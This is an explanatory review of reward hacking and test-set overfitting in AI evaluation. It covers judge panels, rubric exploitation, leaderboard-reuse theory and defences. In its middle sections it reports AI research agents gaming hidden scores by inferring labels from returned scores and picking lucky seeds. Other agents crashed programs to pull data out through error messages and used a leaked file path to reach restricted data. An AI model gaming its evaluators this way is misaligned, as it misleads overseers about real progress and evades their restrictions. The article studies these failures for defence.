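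The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about answers that a search had selected. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that chose an answer tended to overrate that answer too. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, like the one Coste and colleagues built, therefore has less variety than its size suggests.

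The results supported this. On a summarization task, when a single reward model selected the summary, a larger evaluator preferred it to one from the unoptimized model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that differed in their fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% with five that differed in their pretraining seeds. The rule for merging scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, which seems to contradict the earlier study. However, the conservative rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models on this task. Coste and colleagues used even smaller reward models, with noisy labels, for their main results, so each model probably made more errors that a conservative rule could remove.

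Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the optimized models' outputs. An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and omitted numbers, which left less to get wrong. Combining the scores did not discourage these habits because every member of the ensemble gave them higher scores.

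Their explanation is that ensemble members trained with different seeds disagree when they should near the boundary between good and bad answers, where there is plenty of data. An intensive search goes far from the data, where the members have to extrapolate. Networks with similar training often extrapolate in the same direction, so they can agree even when they are wrong.

The evaluator used for measurement can also share the ensemble members' errors, which makes the ensemble look better than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger evaluator was trained on the same preference data as their ensembles. PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, detected more decline during reinforcement learning.

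### Panels of language models

All of these experiments used purpose-trained reward models, most of them tiny by current standards. Since 2025, much of the work has shifted to general-purpose LLMs that follow grading instructions. An experimenter can easily use such judges from several companies, so the panel might be more varied than the one Eisenstein and colleagues could build by changing random seeds.

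Using a variety of judges has so far added less independent information than hoped. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine-judge panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, with stronger dependence among the most capable models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between LLMs and a separate class of automatic judges, so changing the type of judge did not remove the problem either.

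*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model against such a panel. Four models from different families judged each answer to a school mathematics problem, and the reward was their average confidence that it was right. Because the problems had known answers, the experimenters could track true accuracy. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, much as in 2022.

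Averaging still helps a little when the search is short. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. A panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators on average, and overstated the quality of its choice by less. But the panel's mean score picked a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, or fitting weights to the evaluators' errors did not work detectably better than using the mean.

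Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers, and the damage can spread beyond the answers they reject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so the researchers made the judges stricter. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, already answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on questions that were not in the training set. It refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but still named the capitals of present-day countries.

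Those twelve verdicts were the cause. The researchers copied one judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only those twelve by hand. The refusal rate was 5% with all twelve accepted and 90% with all twelve rejected. Yet the model's loss of a category could not be detected from its accuracy or overall abstention rate.

A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models lost 85% and 95% of the category. When one of four judges from different labs rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Yue and Vance got much better results without a judge. They rewarded each model for the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on, and the models lost only about one in ten of the capitals.

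### A weak judge, a strong judge and a hidden panel

Many tasks have no short answer that a judge could mark right or wrong. For these, developers increasingly write a *rubric* for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Judging specific criteria separately should lead to fewer errors than giving a single vague verdict.

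In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its answers. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

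The question was how much of what the model learned to get credit for was real. Every 25 training steps, the researchers computed an *exploitation rate*,

Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where the sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. For each criterion, *w* is its weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and *J* is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. If the model gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Because a single dissenting panel judge is enough to clear a criterion, the measure is fairly conservative.

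Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was for things that no panel judge could find in the answers. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then fell slightly, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

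Part of the rise could occur even if the judge gets no worse, because a larger share of new credits will be mistakes as real improvements run out. But an outside benchmark suggests that the weak judge did harm the model. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

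Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges, including the panel members, with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. On a 100-point measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge scored 80 in both fields, and the weak judge scored 76 and 75. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, there is no particular reason to think the panel was right when the two disagreed. The strong judge's exploitation rate of around 20% may therefore include a good deal of ordinary disagreement. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer because it matched the experts less well than the panel did.

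Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or mere relevance to the topic, in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly identical for both and barely changed during training.

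They take this as a sign that the mistakes come from rubric grading in general rather than from particular models. That may be right, but both training judges came from OpenAI, and so did the models that described and sorted the mistakes. Either way, pairing these two judges would probably have added little, because the weak one seems to grade answers in much the same way as the strong one, but less reliably.

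Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It would have been a useful guide to when to stop training under the weak judge, where the training score never indicated a stopping point. But the signal uses the rubric as its standard of a good answer, so it cannot detect a fault in the rubric.

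### The same judges without the rubric

To look for such faults, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

On a seven-point scale, the judges working without the rubric rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and about one point lower for relevance, factual correctness and overall quality. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

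The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that required the answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. Training on such rubrics therefore rewards a model for adding content but gives it little reward for checking that content. The evidence is only correlational, however, because nobody retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric.

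Calling the second set of judges rubric-free could be misleading, because their instructions amounted to a short general rubric that stressed what the detailed ones neglected. The instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, and told the judges to count false claims and mark down long answers that got several things wrong. No human experts judged the pairs, so the result doesn't prove that the original model was better.

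Changing the judges' instructions seems to have added far more variety to a panel's verdicts than adding a second or third company's model. When they applied a rubric, each of the three panel models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. When the same three judged pairs with and without the rubric, the two majority verdicts matched on only 28% of the prompts where both had a clear winner. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is large.

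Varying the rubric during training produces a slightly different evaluator at each step without the extra judging that adding judges requires. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion counted every time. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable.

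Without this change, their model's score from a stronger hidden judge on medical questions peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the hidden judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Removing a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. This dropout could hardly have helped with criteria missing from the rubric, since a random part of a rubric contains only criteria that are already in it. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar point about defences applied during training, and tries to repair the rubric before training.

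### What disagreement can detect

Afrin and Shihab give a simple account of why users of a panel get warning of some errors and not others. They split each judge's error on an answer into a part that all the judges share and a part *u* of its own, and assume that these parts are independent. Averaging shrinks only the judges' own parts, so correlated errors limit how much it can reduce the total error.

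Now measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the judges have no fixed differences in how generously they score, its expected value for *k* judges is

((k − 1)/k) × var(u).

This formula leaves out the error that the judges share. If five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may have overrated it by three points. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases. Raising all five scores by three points raises the mean and the minimum by three and leaves the disagreement penalty unchanged, so under every merging rule the full error remains in the merged score.

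Disagreement reveals errors that the judges don't share, which is probably why penalizing it worked for Coste and colleagues. But a search that avoids answers on which judges disagree can still favor answers that they all wrongly approve. Unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence after a long search than for an ordinary answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that discarding contested answers may also remove cases where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed.

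An omission in a rubric acts like an error shared by every judge. Suppose that no criterion penalizes invented facts. Every competent judge will then give full marks to an answer that makes every required point and adds ten invented facts. The judges agree because each has applied the rubric correctly, so better judges would agree even more closely. Using judges from different companies makes it less likely that all of them misread a criterion, but it does not compensate for a missing one.

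Finding an error that all the judges share takes a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as an exact answer, an expert's verdict or a judge with different instructions. That measure has errors too. If they are independent of the panel's, they look exactly like an error the whole panel shares, and the panel seems worse than it is. If the outside measure makes the same errors as the panel, as Eisenstein and colleagues' larger evaluator apparently did in part, the panel seems better than it is. Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures, whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, to put an upper limit on how far a search could have been misled. When they tried this on real mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a limit too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

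## A hidden test set that research agents could query without limit

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents could have their work scored on a hidden test set any number of times. The agents never saw the answers, but some still raised their scores without improving their methods.

### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave research agents a problem in *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model teaches a more capable one. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples imperfectly, and the agents had to find a training method that made the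 student perform as well as possible despite the errors.

The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here *student* and *teacher* are the two models' accuracies on the test set, and *ceiling* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Dividing by the gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies small differences. In this example, one percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

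Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result.

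The researchers had removed the correct labels for both the training data and the test data from the agents' workspaces. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit predictions as many times as they wanted.

### Higher scores without better methods

Some agents found shortcuts in the data, mostly in two side tasks. One was to judge whether an answer to a mathematics problem was right. The most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and count answers. The other was to judge whether a piece of code was right. Agents worked out which solutions had probably come from the same language model and which of those groups were more reliable. They also ran the code on their own tests. These shortcuts produce correct labels, but they don't help supervise a model on questions where no such shortcut exists.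 The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to cheat on.

Other agents trained the same method many times with different random seeds and kept the run with the highest score. In an extreme case, an agent used the best run's model to train the next generation of models and repeated the process. Suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 runs will then score nearly two points above the method's average, which adds about 0.09 to the PGR in the example above. Part of that lead may be real, since some seeds do produce better models, and the rest is the winner's curse. The method itself has not improved, so anyone who runs it with a new seed should expect the average result.

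Agents also inferred some of the hidden labels from changes in the returned score, focusing on the few questions where their own predictions were least certain.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Shortcuts and inferred labels should be fairly easy to detect because they leave traces in the code. Lucky seeds are harder to rule out, because reporting the best result of any search selects for luck to some degree.

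Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. Wen and colleagues found that under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. This is probably because most of the tricks need little feedback. An agent can count answers without submitting anything, then confirm with one submission that the shortcut works. A limit of ten also removes nearly all the feedback that an honest search would use.

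The test set had an *out-of-distribution* part, meant to expose methods that work only on familiar data. Its mathematics problems came from a different competition, and its coding problems were harder ones from the same collection. The shortcuts worked there too. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on. The researchers had changed the problems but apparently not how they collected solutions, so the most common answer was still usually right.

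### Trying the methods elsewhere

A better test applied methods that the agents had found on the chat task to the mathematics and coding data. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust a method's settings but not to add or remove parts. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human result was about half that. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

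These results are stronger evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could not have fitted their methods to quirks in data they were not working on. The data wasn't quite untouched, though, since someone tuned the settings on it.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues say this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, while Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody tried the 0.97 method at that scale.

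The method corrects the teacher's labels using the larger model's own preferences between two answers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to be useful, and the researchers had tried only one simple way of eliciting them. A single trial is weak evidence about the agents' other methods. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the results on entirely new ones. Chen and colleagues followed the first recommendation in their later study of ten alignment failures.

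### What a returned score reveals

Every returned score carries some information about the hidden labels. For example, if two submissions differ in a single prediction, the change in accuracy shows which prediction was right.

Overfitting doesn't require targeting particular labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with random guessing. Someone submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the lists kept average about 50.6%. The vote adds up these small advantages, so after 1,000 submissions it would score about 61% on the hidden labels, although it would still be right only half the time on new questions. The best single list of the 1,000 would score only about 52.6% on the hidden labels.

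The difference comes from *adaptivity*, which means using earlier scores to decide what to submit next. If all *k* submissions are fixed in advance, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as

√(log *k* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of hidden labels. With the voting trick, the error grows as

√(*k* / *n*).

Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first by about 1.4 and the second by ten. Many legitimate searches also keep what scored well and combine it, so a search can overfit in this way even if nobody intends to cheat.

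### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores on part of the test data. The organizer chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and the Ladder stores the best score it has returned so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than one step, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it returns the stored score again.

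For example, if the record is 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% gets back 80%, and one that scores 81.4% gets back 81%. The record rises in steps of one point, so it can rise only about 100 times. If there are many more submissions than that, nearly all the answers show only that a submission was not clearly better than the record.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the record is at most of the order of

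(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 26%. But halving the bound takes eight times as many labels, while four times as many would be enough for submissions fixed in advance. The guarantee also covers only the best score so far, so the Ladder doesn't show how good the other candidates are. In a simulation of the voting trick with 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the best of that many random guesses.

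Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version that returns a single bit, whether or not the submission beat the record. This makes the bound easy to derive. Everything the search has learned about the hidden labels when it sets its *j*-th record is when the earlier records occurred. The first submission always sets a record, so among *T* submissions there are at most

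N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

such histories, where C counts the ways to choose *j* − 1 positions out of *T* − 1. Each history leads to one particular candidate, so the search could have ended up with at most *N* different ones. The error is then at most

√(ln(2N / δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 5,000 hidden labels, 50 submissions and an overall failure probability of 5% spread over seven records, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. By the same formula, 5,000 submissions would raise the bound for the seventh record to only 7.1 points.

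These guarantees assume that one Ladder handles every submission from the search. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their findings, as Anthropic's did, should therefore share one Ladder.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, which uses the training data to decide when the hidden data should say anything at all. Their algorithm, called Thresholdout, handles each candidate as follows:

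1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training data and on the hidden holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst could have computed that already.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

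Suppose the threshold is four points. If a candidate scores 71% on the training data and 69% on the holdout data, the analyst will usually get back 71%. If it scores 80% and 60%, the analyst gets back roughly 60% and has one fewer correction left. The analyst therefore learns much from the holdout data only when a candidate has overfitted the training data.

For large budgets and ignoring smaller factors, the number of holdout examples needed is proportional to

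√B × ln(m / β) / τ²,

where *m* is the number of queries, *B* the budget of corrections, τ the permitted error and β the probability of exceeding it. With β at 5%, going from a thousand queries to a million takes only about 1.7 times as much holdout data. Quadrupling the budget roughly doubles the requirement.

But the constants in the proof are very large. Taken literally, the theorem needs about 7 million holdout examples to keep errors below five points over 1,000 queries, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues ran a simulation with less noise and a smaller dataset than the proof would require, and the method still worked. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst selected 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined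 them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. When 20 of the attributes were weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Anthropic's agents had no correct labels even for their training data, so they could not have used the algorithm exactly as described. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training score, so an agent could submit a prediction of its own PGR.

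Thresholdout and the Ladder protect only against fitting to particular test questions. They would have made inferring labels much harder and limited the benefit of lucky seeds, but would not have stopped an agent from counting answers in the mathematics task. The most common answer is usually right on new questions from the same source too, so statistically the shortcut is a real improvement.

### Why overfitting is often mild

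Human competitors have overfitted much less than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues cite two studies from 2019. Roelofs and colleagues analysed Kaggle competitions, and Recht and colleagues built new test data for ImageNet, a heavily used collection of labelled photographs. Improvements on the old test data largely carried over to fresh data, even though the old data had been reused for years.

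Blum and Hardt found the same in the one contest they examined, a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. It drew 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly better on the private test data than on the public data, but chance could explain the difference. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed the rankings.

Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry is well above their previous best. Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful strategies are simple. A winning strategy is mostly a short list of familiar choices, which can't hold much information about individual test questions.

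They tested this with research agents running Claude Opus on eight datasets. One agent searched for a good model using scores on hidden validation data. A second agent condensed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent had to rebuild the model from only that prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens were usually enough to match the original performance. In one case, a recipe for training a language model with about 30 non-standard choices still worked after being cut to 16 tokens. In a separate experiment, searching agents that received only the Ladder's one-bit answers did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

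The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to rebuild the models from short prompts. Used as a test for cheating, this rebuilding procedure flagged every inflated result and 9% of the others.

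The experiment changed both the agents' access and their instructions, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. Anthropic's agents had no direct access to test labels and still found ways to use them, which suggests that hiding the data isn't enough when agents are pushed hard to raise a score. The procedure would also pass some of their tricks, because a rule like "choose the most common answer" fits easily into 32 tokens.

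### Choosing the winner on MLE-bench

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) that measured how much earlier research agents lost by selecting their final entry with an imperfect score. The agents worked on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions, and normally submitted the candidate with the best validation score. When the experimenters instead picked the candidate with the best test score, the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

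That gap is better read as the most that improved selection could have gained from those candidates than as a pure measure of overfitting. Someone who can see the test scores will also pick candidates that were merely lucky on the test, so there would be a gap even if the validation score were unbiased.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list several reasons for the gap. Agents reported their own scores and sometimes gamed them. They used the same validation data to guide the search and to choose the winner. Bugs inflated some scores. The data was also split at random, so a worse candidate could win by getting an easy split.

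Their own system, AIRA2, fixes the splits before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data. Another 10% provides the search score, and the last 10% is used only to pick the winner after the search ends. A separate program computes all the scores, and the agents never see the labels for either 10% portion. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, AIRA2 ranked on average above 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier system. AIRA2 also had better agents and more computing power per hour, so the new evaluation accounts for only part of that lead.

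A more informative finding is that results kept improving as the search went on, whereas earlier systems had levelled off or declined. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one component at a time and concluded that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from memorizing the data. If so, measuring every candidate in the same way would have solved much of the problem even without a second hidden set.

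*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct estimate of overfitting. Its agents evolved rules for online bin packing, the task on which FunSearch had beaten the best-fit rule. Each run scored 90 new candidates on the same 100 hidden lists of items. With the three language models tried, the final rules used 3.4% to 4.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum on those lists, compared with 6.6% for best fit. On 100 fresh lists of the same kind, the evolved rules did worse by 0.26 to 0.30 percentage points. Some of that difference could be chance, because scores also shifted for two rules that had not been fitted to the hidden lists. On the fresh lists, best fit did 0.16 points better and FunSearch's rule did 0.11 points worse. Overfitting therefore accounts for at most a few tenths of a point of the evolved rules' two-to-three-point gain over best fit.

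### Opening the test only at the end

The surest way to keep information about a test from leaking into a search is to run the test only after the search ends. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that does this. It measures how well a language model can improve a *harness*, the code that gives another model its instructions and tools and controls how it works through a task.

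The model under test starts from a minimal harness and has up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve it. In each round it can run the harness on 160 visible tasks and study the scores, the feedback and a full record of what happened. When the run ends, the benchmark freezes the harness and then runs it on 448 other tasks. No score from those tasks can influence the harness, so the ordinary error bound for a single test applies, regardless of how many versions the search tried.

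Of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best harness. It scored 46.3 on the held-out tasks, compared with 29.7 for the starting harness and 47.5 for a combination of harnesses built by people. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between models mean little.

Sealing the tasks leaves some problems. The visible and held-out tasks come from the same five public benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness sorts tasks by type and has separate procedures for the two office-work benchmarks. Those procedures help on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks but may help less on other office work. The same language model also grades answers on both sets wherever a task needs a judge, so a harness that exploited a weakness in that judge would have scored higher on the held-out tasks too.

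The choice of tasks may also have influenced the ranking. Huang and colleagues kept tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, and judged this using 12 harnesses written by four models. Three of those models then took the top three places. They may simply be the best, but the selection could have favored the kinds of improvement they tend to make.

The test set also stays sealed only for the first search. Once developers use its results to guide another run, Blum and Hardt's analysis applies again.

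### Leaks outside the score

All the guarantees for reused test sets cover only the information that reaches the search through scores. Software often returns other output, such as error messages, which can also leak information about the test set. Peng and colleagues checked their AgenticEvolve runs for such leaks by reviewing the recorded code, program output and model reasoning.

In the 90 runs on bin packing and a factory-scheduling task, 131 evaluations failed, and in 120 of them the error message showed where the evaluator's files were stored. The audit found no agent that used this information. In two runs, agents deliberately made their programs fail so that the error messages would return results they had computed, but these included no hidden data. In three other cases, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden test data from the scores or from guesses about how the experimenters had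 generated it. One claimed success, but only 1.1% of its values matched, about what chance would produce.

A leak did matter in an earlier run on a different task, discovering the equation behind a set of measurements. The agents in this version of the experiment were supposed to see only scores, but an error message revealed a file location. Later programs used it to load and analyse the training data and return the results in further error messages. The key number they recovered then reached the run's other two agents, because the system periodically offers each agent the others' best programs. The programs reached the training data, not the test data, but they still got around the restriction that the experiment was designed to study.

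Peng and colleagues discarded those runs and repeated them with stricter rules. The evaluator now returned only the error type and its location in the candidate's own code, and it rejected programs that tried to open files. In the repeated runs, agents made 14 more attempts to get information out of the evaluator, and none succeeded.

A single error message can reveal far more than the one bit that the strict version of the Ladder allows, and so break its guarantee. The programs in this experiment still ran without an operating-system sandbox, which would have blocked access to other files. The claim that nothing else leaked therefore depends on the audit, which can detect only leaks that appear in the records.

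## Ten alignment failures scored by several benchmarks at once

Keeping a test set hidden protects mainly against fitting to its particular questions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined a hidden benchmark with four other defences in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of their study of ten alignment failures. They merged several benchmarks into one search score, required each method to pass a check on general ability, reviewed its code automatically, and ran audits in which another model tried to provoke the failure. This is probably the fullest combination of defences anyone has documented.

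For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature and each other's results, then wrote programs to train a small open model that showed the failure clearly. Each program ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model. The agents submitted models and never saw the test questions, so they could not work out hidden labels by changing individual predictions, as some agents in the weak-to-strong study had done.

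### Merging the benchmarks

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

c_b = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b).

The search score was the geometric mean of these fractions,

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n),

or zero if any of them was zero or negative.

Suppose an untrained model scores 50% on one benchmark and 60% on another. Method A raises these scores to 90% and 68%, which closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on the first benchmark and 20% on the second. Method B raises them to 75% and 80%, closing half of each gap. The ordinary mean of the fractions closed is 50% for both methods. The geometric mean is 50% for B but only 40% for A, and it would be zero if A had left the second benchmark unchanged. The geometric mean also rises more when a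 method improves on its weaker benchmark. Raising A's 20% to 30% would increase its geometric mean to 49%, while raising its 80% to 90% would increase it only to 42%.

This happened in a restricted run against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agents in this run could use only the simplest kind of training, on public data. Their best method closed 41.0% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but only 1.5% on one about judging people's conduct, and scored 6.0% overall. In the unrestricted run, the best method closed 67.7% of the first gap and 33.3% of the second, and scored 26.4% overall. That was the lowest final score among the ten failures, and the highest was 96%, for reward hacking.

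Runs with only one benchmark show what the others contributed. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in data that a model processes. A team that optimized against a single benchmark for this failure closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On the two other benchmarks from the full search, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The method's geometric mean over all three would have been zero.

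The method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so it would have passed as a success in a search with one visible benchmark and one hidden one. This is the study's best evidence that merging several benchmarks caught a problem another defence missed, although it comes from a single run.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three measures it had not been optimized for, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the blog version, one of those measures is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so the average mixes safety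 with helpfulness. It also combines one rise with two falls, so the winners changed the model's behavior elsewhere without making it generally better.

These experiments compare one benchmark with several, but they don't test whether the geometric mean works better than an ordinary mean or a minimum. Some sets of benchmarks are also less varied than others. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and required it to differ from the rest of its set in subject, data source, scorer or form of conversation. But all three deception benchmarks come from one collection, MASK, which defines lying as contradicting what the model says it believes when it isn't under pressure. None of the three will measure a kind of deception that falls outside that definition.

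### What the capability gate let through

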